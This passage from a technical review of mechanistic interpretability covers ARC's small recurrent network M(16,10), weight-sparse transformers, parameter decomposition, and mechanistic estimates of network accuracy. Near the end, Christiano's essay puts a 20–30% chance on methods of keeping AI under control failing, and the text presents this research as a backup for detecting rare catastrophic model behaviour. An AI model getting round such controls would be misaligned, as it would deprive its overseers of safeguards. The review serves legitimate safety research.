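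One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If it predicts what the network will do and how to change it, a rival explanation that does the same isn't a serious problem. Méloux and colleagues consider this defensible, provided researchers state what they want the explanation for. For researchers who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria: it must account for the whole state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

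Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work the same way without naming the algorithm either one uses. They agree that a model can match an algorithm without implementing it. They alter parts of a model that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the altered copies resemble the original more than they resemble the other model. They tried this on six hand-coded ways of checking whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between models that sort in different ways and 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

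### What an argument from the weights avoids

The XOR result casts less doubt on ARC's formulas. A logic-gate label only requires that a neuron's activations fall into two separate ranges, and with two binary inputs there are few activations to separate. But a formula for neuron 2 has to give the right value for every sequence of real numbers. The weights and the choice of neuron determine this function uniquely, though it can be written in different ways.

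The weights show that neurons 2 and 4 compute the running maximum, but they don't rule out that some of the eleven unexplained neurons hold it too. We could test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces the pair's activations with those from an input that has a different maximum. If the network's final answer still follows the original maximum, the network must have another source for it.

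Another objection is that interventions can put the network in states it never enters on its own. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Critics argued that an intervention may activate "dormant pathways", connections that play no part in normal operation, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. In M(16,10), a swap that switches on neurons 4 and 7 together could put the dense neurons in such a state, because they would not normally receive both signals at once.

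ARC's argument for the pair avoids the problem because it requires no intervention. It also covers the unusual states, since the equation s(t+1) = max(x(t), s(t)) holds for any two non-negative activations, including the artificial 2.7 from the partial swap. The formulas for neurons 6 and 1, however, describe the history of the sequence correctly only if the neurons they depend on still hold values from that sequence.

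The argument also avoids a weakness of regression, which can fit well merely because two quantities usually go together, like the values of neurons 6 and 7. ARC derived the running maximum from the connections that produce it, so the formula holds even on sequences without the usual correlations. But because the derivation uses rounded weights, it doesn't show how closely the trained neurons follow the formula. Only the first two tests, with the leakage cut and with unusual inputs, can measure that.

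## Training or decomposing networks so that separable groups appear

ARC could derive formulas for M(16,10) because neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the rest of the network. Most trained networks have few such neurons. A typical neuron takes part in several computations, so its row of the weight matrix has many large entries. Most of the eleven unexplained neurons also have rows like this. To address this problem, researchers have tried training networks in which most weights are zero and splitting the weights of a finished network into simple parts.

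### More features than neurons

One explanation for the crowding is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, 2022) points out that large language models store information about little-known people, presumably more of them than the models have neurons.

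Elhage's toy network squeezes a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden neurons and then tries to reconstruct it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Here Wx is the list of hidden activations, to which this network applies no ReLU. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of biases. Suppose there are three features, two hidden neurons and no biases. A good W gives each feature its own direction in the plane, with 120° between them:

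neuron 1 = x₁ − 0.5 x₂ − 0.5 x₃

neuron 2 = 0.87 x₂ − 0.87 x₃

The network then reconstructs each feature as its true value minus half the sum of the other two, with ReLU cutting off anything negative.

| Features | Neurons 1 and 2 | Sums before ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
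| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect if only one feature is present and wrong if two or three are. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the network makes a mistake on 0.7% of inputs. A network that gave one neuron to each of two features and ignored the third would be wrong on 5%. The two error rates are equal when each feature is present half the time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates the same effect in the toy network, which stores more features as they become rarer.

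Both neurons in the example have short, exact formulas, but the formulas don't help much in telling which features are present. Neuron 1 has the value 0.5 when the first feature is present at half strength, and also when the first two features are both present at full strength. With thousands of features, each neuron's formula would have thousands of terms, and no small group of neurons would represent any one feature.

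### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this crowding during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and allowed each one only a small number of nonzero weights. This limits the weights directly, whereas Filan and colleagues had rewarded networks for weights that fall into clusters.

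After each training step, a program sets all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. It keeps every entry at first, then steadily fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each location. Selecting weights by size is less risky here than in a finished network because the remaining weights can adjust at the next training step.

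To see whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and single attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches to reduce both the task error and the number of nodes that stay on. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text (mean ablation). The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

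When the sparse and dense models predicted ordinary code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

### Closing a quotation mark

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it relies on attention. In attention, each position in the text produces a key and a value, and the current position produces a query. The products of the query with the keys determine the weight of each position's value in an average.

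1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.
3. The query at the last position is nearly constant, so the head attends to whichever position has a large key, which is the opening mark.
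4. The head copies that position's value to the end of the text. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Gao and colleagues describe this circuit in words and a diagram, but it is small enough to write as a formula. Suppose the key neuron is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the value is v at the mark (+1 for double, −1 for single) and 0 elsewhere. If s is the attention score of the mark and the text has n tokens (the pieces into which the model divides text), the head's output is

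v eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1).

With a made-up score of 8, the output is 0.98 v for 50 tokens and 0.92 v for 256. The formula holds for text with a single opening mark. With one mark of each kind, the two values would cancel.

The main components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. It is therefore not isolated in the way that neurons 2 and 4 are, but on the one task Gao and colleagues tested, it works when the other nodes are frozen at their averages. They also checked what the nodes respond to in ordinary code and found that only some keep exactly the same meaning there.

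### A formula that predicts mistakes

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head with a query close to zero gives every position the same weight, so it simply averages. Because its value is high at opening brackets, its output is roughly

B / n

where B is the number of opening brackets and n the number of tokens. A later head compares this number with a threshold and predicts two closing brackets if it is high enough.

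The formula gives the same result for one bracket among 20 tokens as for two among 40, and Gao and colleagues used this weakness to predict mistakes. They put unmatched opening brackets into a comment before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. They also made nested lists very long, which diluted the average, and the model closed them with only one. The full model, not just the extracted circuit, made the second mistake.

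Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Their simplified bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, along with 1,217 edges. For a third task, remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could only outline a two-step copying procedure across two attention heads. Weight-sparse training therefore produces a smaller graph, but a person still has to turn it into a formula, and so far this has worked for simple behaviours.

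A closed form also has to predict how large an activation is, not just when a neuron is on. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every activation in a circuit with one of two fixed values. The circuits could still do many tasks, but some nodes need more than two values. For example, the node for nesting depth has three levels: outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. The circuits also do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation.

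### What sparsity costs

Setting more weights to zero without changing the total number of parameters makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability.

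Weight-sparse models are inefficient partly because of the hardware. The fastest circuits on an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, so they rule out training frontier models this way. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists the scaling limit and the computation required as open problems.

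Researchers have since used sparse models to study both smaller and larger structures. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers have a meaning of their own, which is not true of dense models. Such weights suit the kind of analysis ARC did, where each of the 15 large weights has a clear role in a formula.

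*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies a harder task, predicting steps of formal mathematical proofs. Its main models have about 416 million parameters, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights set to zero and three training runs at each level. The sparsest models keep about 42 million nonzero weights, or one in ten, far more than the one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models.

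### Whether dense models work the same way

A network trained to be sparse may solve a task differently from an ordinary one. If so, its circuits would be easy to read but would explain only that network. Gao and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against this possibility, though they call the evidence preliminary.

Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same parts of a text poorly, and their losses on individual tokens are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. As with the thirty parity networks, this similar behaviour is only weak evidence that the models use similar mechanisms.

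The bracket experiment is more convincing. A sparse circuit led to the prediction that very long lists would cause mistakes, and they also did so in dense models of similar ability. Because the mistake is fairly specific, this suggests that the dense models also average over the text, but it doesn't show that they use the same steps before and after the average.

For the third piece of evidence, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators called bridges that convert each layer's activations from one model to the other. They also used mixed runs, in which one model processes the early layers and the other processes the rest, and trained the sparse model and the bridges to make the output match the dense model's. They then took text with an opening double quotation mark and set one channel of the sparse model to the value it has when the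 opening mark is single. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test on another task, where the alternatives were a colon and a new line, had a smaller effect.

The bridges show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses. But training pushed these two models to agree, so the result is weak evidence about sparse models trained alone. Gao and colleagues find it plausible that the same circuit patterns appear in both kinds of model, and they propose testing this with larger sparse models, up to GPT-3's level of ability.

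### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Parameter decomposition avoids the objection by starting with the network one wants to explain. It expresses the network's weights as a sum of simpler sets of weights, called components, so that only a few of them are needed to process each input.

In the three-feature example, dividing the network into neurons fails, but this approach can divide it into three separable parts. W has two rows, one per neuron, and three columns, one per feature. Let Z₁ be a copy of W with zeros in all but the first column, and define Z₂ and Z₃ in the same way for the second and third columns. The three matrices add up to W. If only the first feature is present, the network gives the same output with Z₁ in place of W, so Z₂ and Z₃ are unnecessary for that input.

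Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Write θ for all the original weights, P₁ to P_C for the components, and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + … + P_C

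minimality: D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

simplicity: Σ_c s_c(x) Σ |λ_c|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

Faithfulness makes the components add up to the original weights. For minimality, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and κ(x) is the sum of the k components with the largest effects. D measures how much the output from those k components alone differs from the original output. In the simplicity loss, s_c(x) is 1 for those k components and 0 for the rest, and λ_c are the singular values of a component's matrices. The loss favours matrices with few nonzero singular values. A rank-one matrix, which has only one, responds to a single combination of its inputs and produces a single output pattern, as Z₁ does.

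APD has practical problems. Every component is as large as the whole network, and someone has to choose k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both with a second method, SPD. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, U_c V_cᵀ, and trains a small function to predict the importance g_c(x) of each piece for each input, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by

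m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 keeps its full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can end up at any strength. The total loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_output + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ |g_c(x)|ᵖ

L_faithfulness again compares the sum of the pieces with the original weights. L_output measures how much the random strengths change the network's output, and L_layer does the same with random strengths in one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importances towards 0, and the β's set the balance between the terms.

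In the three-feature example, when only the first feature is present, with value 1, the correct importances of Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are 1, 0 and 0. The second and third sums before ReLU stay at or below zero whatever strengths Z₂ and Z₃ receive, and the output remains 1, 0, 0. If the importance of Z₁ were also 0, a random strength of 0.5 would reduce the first output to 0.25, because the network uses W twice. L_output would then rise, and training would raise the importance of Z₁.

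### Results where the parts are known

Both methods were tried on larger versions of this toy network, where the true parts are the columns of W. The table compares each column with the best-matching component. A direction score of 1 means the two point the same way, and a size ratio of 1 means they are equally large.

| Toy network | APD direction | APD size | SPD direction | SPD size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
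| 5 features, 2 neurons | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 neurons | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 neurons, extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 neurons, extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The extra layer copies the hidden activations unchanged. It tests whether a method reports parts that don't exist, since one could describe the copying separately for each of the five features. In the smaller network, SPD split this layer into only two rank-one pieces, the fewest that can add up to a two-by-two identity matrix.

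In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons learned to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. Both methods found 100 parts in the weights leading into the neurons, one per input, although each part involves many neurons. For the weights leading out, APD again found about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 pieces that are active together and form one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD's result was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They did not know beforehand which result to expect, so the test could not independently confirm either method for these weights. SPD also splits the outgoing weights into roughly 100 pieces if β₃ is set too high.

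The decomposition gives closed forms for the toy networks. In the three-feature example, Z₁ alone reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(x₁), and the other two parts do the same for their features. Each formula describes a part of the weights that spans multiple neurons, so the formulas describe the computation without giving any neuron a simpler formula.

### From toy networks to a language model

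*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version, VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For the unimportant pieces, VPD looks for the strengths that damage the output most, instead of choosing strengths at random. Suppose the output fails only if ten particular pieces are all below half strength. Random strengths would reveal the failure about once in 1,024 tries, so a faulty decomposition could easily pass. Gross and colleagues used similar worst-case assumptions in their proofs.

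Many of the resulting pieces have roles that a person can name. For example, two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The pieces in attention layers often span several heads, so analyzing each head separately would miss them. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how pieces interact when the model chooses a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket, and edited the weights by hand to change its predictions about emotions.

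For a language model, the method produces labelled pieces and a graph of their interactions, which its developers present as a basis for further analysis. Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute needed by looking only for the pieces that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one large component. They used this to extract the part of a small language model that handles CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

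Parameter decomposition suits M(16,10) better than sparse training, which would produce a different network and leave the existing 432 weights unexplained. The method assumes that each input needs only some of the parts, which is partly true of M(16,10). Neuron 4 is off on nearly 80% of steps, and when it is off, its outgoing weights have no effect on the next step. But the parts of the toy networks are easy to separate because most features are absent from any one input, whereas every Gaussian sequence gives M(16,10) ten nonzero numbers.

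## From neuron formulas to the accuracy of the whole network

A formula for a neuron, or for one piece of the weights, describes only part of a network. ARC has a test for the whole. Someone who fully understands M(16,10) should be able to deduce from its 432 weights that it is right 95.3% of the time. For ARC, an explanation of a trained model amounts to a deduction of this kind, which it calls a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss. (Training reduces the loss, not the error rate, but the two are closely related and ARC mostly works with accuracy.)

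An estimate counts as mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme case. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests its average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found nothing in the structure that connects those 100 inputs to the others. To return 1, it needs an explanation of why the output is always 1.

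Mechanistic estimates can be very crude. M(16,10) outputs one of ten positions, so one could estimate its accuracy at 10% before any analysis. The region analysis of M(2,2) gave a much better estimate, close to the measured error rate.

With ARC's formulas, we can make estimates for the neurons they describe without running the network. For example, neuron 4 is on after the tenth number only if that number is the largest and is positive, which has a probability of 1/10 × 1,023/1,024, or 9.99%. This figure ignores the approximation error. It is harder to get from such figures to the accuracy of the whole network.

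### Squared error against computing cost

The more practical of ARC's two ways to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. Sampling estimates accuracy by running the network on N random inputs and counting the right answers. If the true accuracy is p, the average squared error is p(1 − p)/N. For M(16,10), p(1 − p) is 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.045, and one run takes about 2,600 multiplications.

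| Random inputs | Multiplications | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 21 |
| 100 | 260,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 26 million | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 billion | 0.02 |

Sampling is hard to beat as a way to estimate the network's accuracy. The crude estimate of 10% is off by 85 points. Testing the network on a single random input usually gives a closer estimate, even though that estimate can only be 0% or 100%.

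ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always keep up. Its matching sampling principle holds that, for any network, some short explanation would let an estimator achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ V/N

at a cost comparable to N runs of the network. V is the variance of the output over random inputs, and "short" means that the explanation is at most about as long as the list of weights. The principle has no proof, and it isn't fully formal because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

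We can estimate the accuracy of M(16,10) by sampling with very little computation, but ARC wants another method because sampling fails for very rare events, such as a powerful AI system doing something catastrophic. ARC imagines a detector that raises an alarm only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The alarm then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million runs and multiply the results. Real networks won't divide so neatly into independent conditions, but the example shows how many runs we could avoid by knowing the structure.

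### The surprise count for M(2,2)

ARC's other standard, surprise accounting, is stricter. It measures coincidences in bits, where a result with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits. The total is the surprise of everything that had to be checked for the explanation, plus any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the estimate. An explanation can't score well by listing coincidences, because each one adds to the total.

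For M(2,2), ARC counts as follows.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Check the signs of all ten parameters | 10 |
| Check whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in the four regions where one neuron is on | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the two regions where both are on | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy | about 0 |
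| Total | about 40 |

Standardising the weights adds nothing to the total, because one can do that to any network of this kind. Deducing the six regions from the signs and sizes also adds nothing. More than half of the total comes from two pairs of coefficients being nearly equal, which is also why the network is so accurate.

ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Loosely, the explanation must contain no more coincidence than training put in. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But ARC hasn't measured the optimisation directly. The only firm limit it gives is the number of bits in the weights, which is 320 if each of the ten weights takes 32 bits.

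The same method would fail badly on M(16,10). Its weights take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, and the upper bound on its number of linear regions is about 4 × 10³¹. Even if the true number is far smaller, checking the regions one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

The five neuron formulas avoid this explosion, but they rely on 70 weights being close to zero. If each weight had a one in ten chance of being that small, the 70 coincidences would add about 230 bits of surprise. That could be acceptable if the formulas then made the 95.3% accuracy less surprising, but so far nobody has derived the accuracy from them.

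### Why five formulas do not give an estimate

The network's answer depends on all sixteen activations, so calculating its accuracy requires knowing how they vary together and how they relate to the position of the second-largest number. With formulas for five neurons, one could at best calculate the accuracy of a network with only those five. That accuracy could not exceed about 19%, which is 76 percentage points below the full network's.

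Running M(16,10) with the formulas in place of the five neurons would not help, because measuring its accuracy that way is still sampling.

ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine formulas like these with the case-by-case method it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this. It has publicly challenged others to design a method that estimates the accuracy of M(16,10) mechanistically and matches random sampling in squared error at every computing budget. For most of the larger networks in AlgZoo, including this one, ARC would regard success as a major research breakthrough.

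A method could estimate one network's accuracy correctly by luck, or because its designer already knew it was 95.3%. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies. Another test, which takes more work, uses networks trained from different random starts. ARC supplies five with the same architecture as M(16,10).

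Rounded formulas describe neuron 2 as the running maximum in every noisy copy of the network, so on their own they can't predict which copies are more accurate. To pass the noise test, a method has to use the actual weights, including the small deviations that rounding removes. The retrained networks are a harder test because nobody has shown that they contain a pair like neurons 2 and 4.

No published solution is known as of early October 2026. The most serious public attempts are the two in the comments on ARC's post. Keane went furthest, but he didn't arrive at an accuracy for Gaussian sequences.

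### Proofs that grade an explanation

Researchers can also use an explanation of a network to formally prove a bound on its accuracy. Such a proof gives a guarantee, such as "at least 90% accurate", whereas ARC wants a best guess. Gross and colleagues constructed proofs of this kind for their maximum-finding transformers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy, with a proof that the bound holds. The explanation can come from any source. A good one should lead to a tight bound, meaning one close to the true accuracy, and to a proof that takes little computation. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence for both effects. They propose using the tightness of the bound to grade how faithfully an explanation describes the model, because the proof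 has to use the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out.

Small errors built up and loosened the bounds of their shorter proofs. They also could not significantly shorten the part of the proof that covers how the model turns the number it attends to into an output.

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very simple, with one layer of attention and no neurons of the kind in M(16,10), and that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about them. Yip and colleagues later proved bounds for a layer of ReLU neurons that does modular addition, and *Evaluating Explanations* cites two further uses of compact proofs, from 2024 and 2025. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case as a possible remedy for the accumulating errors, which would no longer give a proof but something close to what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate.

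### An estimate for a transformer that finds a maximum

Gabriel Wu, a former ARC intern, made an early estimate of this kind in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024). Wu estimated the accuracy of a transformer that finds the largest of ten different whole numbers between 1 and 64. Like the models that Gross and colleagues used, the transformer has one layer of attention and no separate layer of neurons. Wu measures "soft" accuracy, the average probability that the model gives to the right answer.

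The estimator follows probability distributions through the model, without running the model on any input. It stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. As a simpler example with two groups instead of ten, suppose one quantity is summarised by 1 and 3 and another by 0 and 10. If they are independent, their sum is equally likely to be 1, 3, 11 or 13. Averaging the lower two and the upper two gives a new summary, 2 and 12.

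Wu applies this separately for each number v that could be the largest.

1. Given that v is the largest and given the last number in the sequence, work out the distribution of the attention score at the position of v and at the other positions.
2. Convert the scores into shares of attention, treating the scores as independent, and average over the last number.
3. Combine the shares with the model's weights to get the distribution of each logit, again treating its parts as independent.
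4. Convert the logits into the probability of answering v, and take the average.

The final estimate averages these 64 results, weighted by how often each number is the largest. The independence assumptions are generally false, so they could not be used in a proof, and the method relies on their errors being small or cancelling.

On the trained model, the estimated accuracy was 0.99992 and the true accuracy was 0.99990. This is a weak test, because a guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. Wu therefore added noise to every parameter and tried 100 noisy copies with a wide range of accuracies. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Testing a noisy copy on 400 random inputs would give a typical error of 2.5 points or less, so the estimator is informative but not especially precise. Using more than ten groups lowers the estimates,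 so the coarseness of the ten-group summary may account for some of the excess.

Wu did not do a surprise count and strongly suspected that the argument would exceed its allowance. He also did not compare how much compute the estimator and sampling each need. His work is still the closest thing to a worked solution for a trained network with a similar task. The human only had to treat the largest number separately from the rest and rearrange the algebra accordingly, and the program did everything else.

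### Wide networks with random weights

A method ARC published in May 2026 clearly beats sampling at finding the average output, over Gaussian inputs, of wide layered networks with random weights.

A neuron's average activation is easy to compute in the first layer. Suppose a neuron has weights of 3 and 4 on two independent standard Gaussian inputs. Its weighted sum is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π) after ReLU, so this neuron's average activation is about 1.99.

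Later layers are harder to analyze because activations are no longer Gaussian after passing through ReLU, and neurons that share inputs vary together. ARC tracks both effects with cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean, variance and covariance. Higher cumulants are zero for Gaussian distributions, so they measure how far a distribution departs from Gaussian. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, dropping terms that contribute too little to justify computing them. A few corrections are enough in a wide layer, because each neuron's input is a sum of many small contributions and is therefore nearly Gaussian.

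The best version of the algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling to reach the same error, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the operations. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about probabilities well below 1/N, but with a similar number of operations, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, though, because ARC had not tried to optimise them for the hardware.

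*Competing with sampling* describes an older problem, more directly linked to activation patterns, of finding the probability that every neuron in a single random layer is on at once. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains the solution in more detail. The algorithm adds the neurons one at a time and simplifies its description after each to keep it from growing exponentially. ARC reports that this roughly matches sampling. The same approach works for some classic counting problems with enough symmetry.

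None of this transfers easily to M(16,10). Neuron 4, for example, is zero after the last number in nine out of ten sequences, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. Because recurrent networks use the same weights at every step, ARC also expects them to be much harder than layered ones, even when the weights are random. To extend the method to trained networks, ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which departures from a Gaussian distribution matter, and to update this advice after each step of training. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction in which random networks are the base case, and it expects the inductive step to be much harder.

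### A contest to improve the estimates

ARC's algorithms get worse as networks become deeper, and in May 2026 ARC invited others to improve them through the White-Box Estimation Challenge. ARC conceded in the announcement that good estimates for trained networks are hard to get "even for tiny models". The contest therefore uses random networks, at first with eight layers of 256 neurons. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, scores the predictions by their squared error and gives a bonus for using less computation than allowed.

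The networks in the first main phase, which opened in June, had 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the computing budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The reference answers came from sampling with about 15,000 times as much computation. Prizes across both phases totalled more than $150,000. AIcrowd planned to announce the results on October 1, 2026, but no public results are known yet.

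Many submissions to the contest scored well, but far fewer came with a public explanation of how they did it. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, cites a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions. He found that 864 scored better than his own, and almost none of those 864 had a public description. The survey attributes this to the prizes, which give contestants who hope to win on score a reason to keep their methods secret.

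### Small models first, or large models now

ARC released AlgZoo during a debate over whether interpretability researchers should aim to understand networks completely (the "ambitious" approach) or use partial understanding of large models to solve practical problems (the "pragmatic" approach).

ARC justifies starting with small networks partly by the tasks they perform. Language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so fully understanding one would require understanding how it does this.

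This argument is weaker than it looks, because a language model's method might be easier to follow. A language model has access to all ten numbers when it answers, while M(16,10) has to compress them into sixteen activations as they arrive. But language models also have dense weights, which are the main obstacle to deriving more formulas for M(16,10).

Pragmatists can point to results that required no accuracy estimate, such as the rough formula Gao and colleagues found for their bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes in ordinary dense models. Someone who needs to find a fault in a model already in use may get more from a partial explanation this year than from a complete theory of toy networks. But partial explanations don't show how much they miss, so a researcher who has explained one circuit can't conclude that the rest of the model contains nothing dangerous.

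Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, defends the ambitious side as a gamble. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of keeping AI under control will fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as the best backup plan if they do. The plan assumes that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

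In a reply to a commenter, Christiano accepts that developers could reduce the danger considerably by pushing existing methods much further, and he calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's. If existing methods would be enough with more work, it would be better to put the effort into them.

M(16,10) is relevant to his second assumption. Training its 432 weights takes little compute, but explaining them has so far been much harder. The people who tried worked largely by hand, though, and Christiano hopes that an automatic search could find explanations the way training finds weights. *Competing with sampling* states more precisely the hope that any training procedure should have a matching explaining procedure that takes about as long. Nobody has yet tested this on a network like M(16,10).

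### Whether an estimate is an explanation

Meeting ARC's challenge might not count as explaining the network. The simplest objection is that the "explanation" could be just the number 95.3%. ARC noticed this problem in its first version of the matching sampling principle. The revised version gives the network a second input, which selects one of many questions about the network, and requires good estimates on average over randomly chosen questions. A short explanation can't list all the answers, so it has to contain information from which they can be derived.

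Another objection is that nobody may be able to read the explanations. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be as long as the networks themselves and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read them and return the estimate. ARC accepts that this departs from the usual goal of the field and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". A reliable estimate may be enough for someone who wants to know how likely a model is to do something catastrophic, but someone who wants to redesign the model or check the reasoning behind the estimate would need more.

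A formula can also explain a neuron without improving an estimate for the whole network. A reader can use the formula for neuron 2 to predict what the neuron will do on any sequence, and what should happen if someone replaces its activation halfway through. But the formula doesn't score on either of ARC's measures until it improves an estimate. *Evaluating Explanations* uses a broader standard, in which accuracy is one virtue of an explanation among others such as simplicity and precision. The formulas are good explanations of five neurons by that standard, regardless of how much they improve an estimate for all sixteen.

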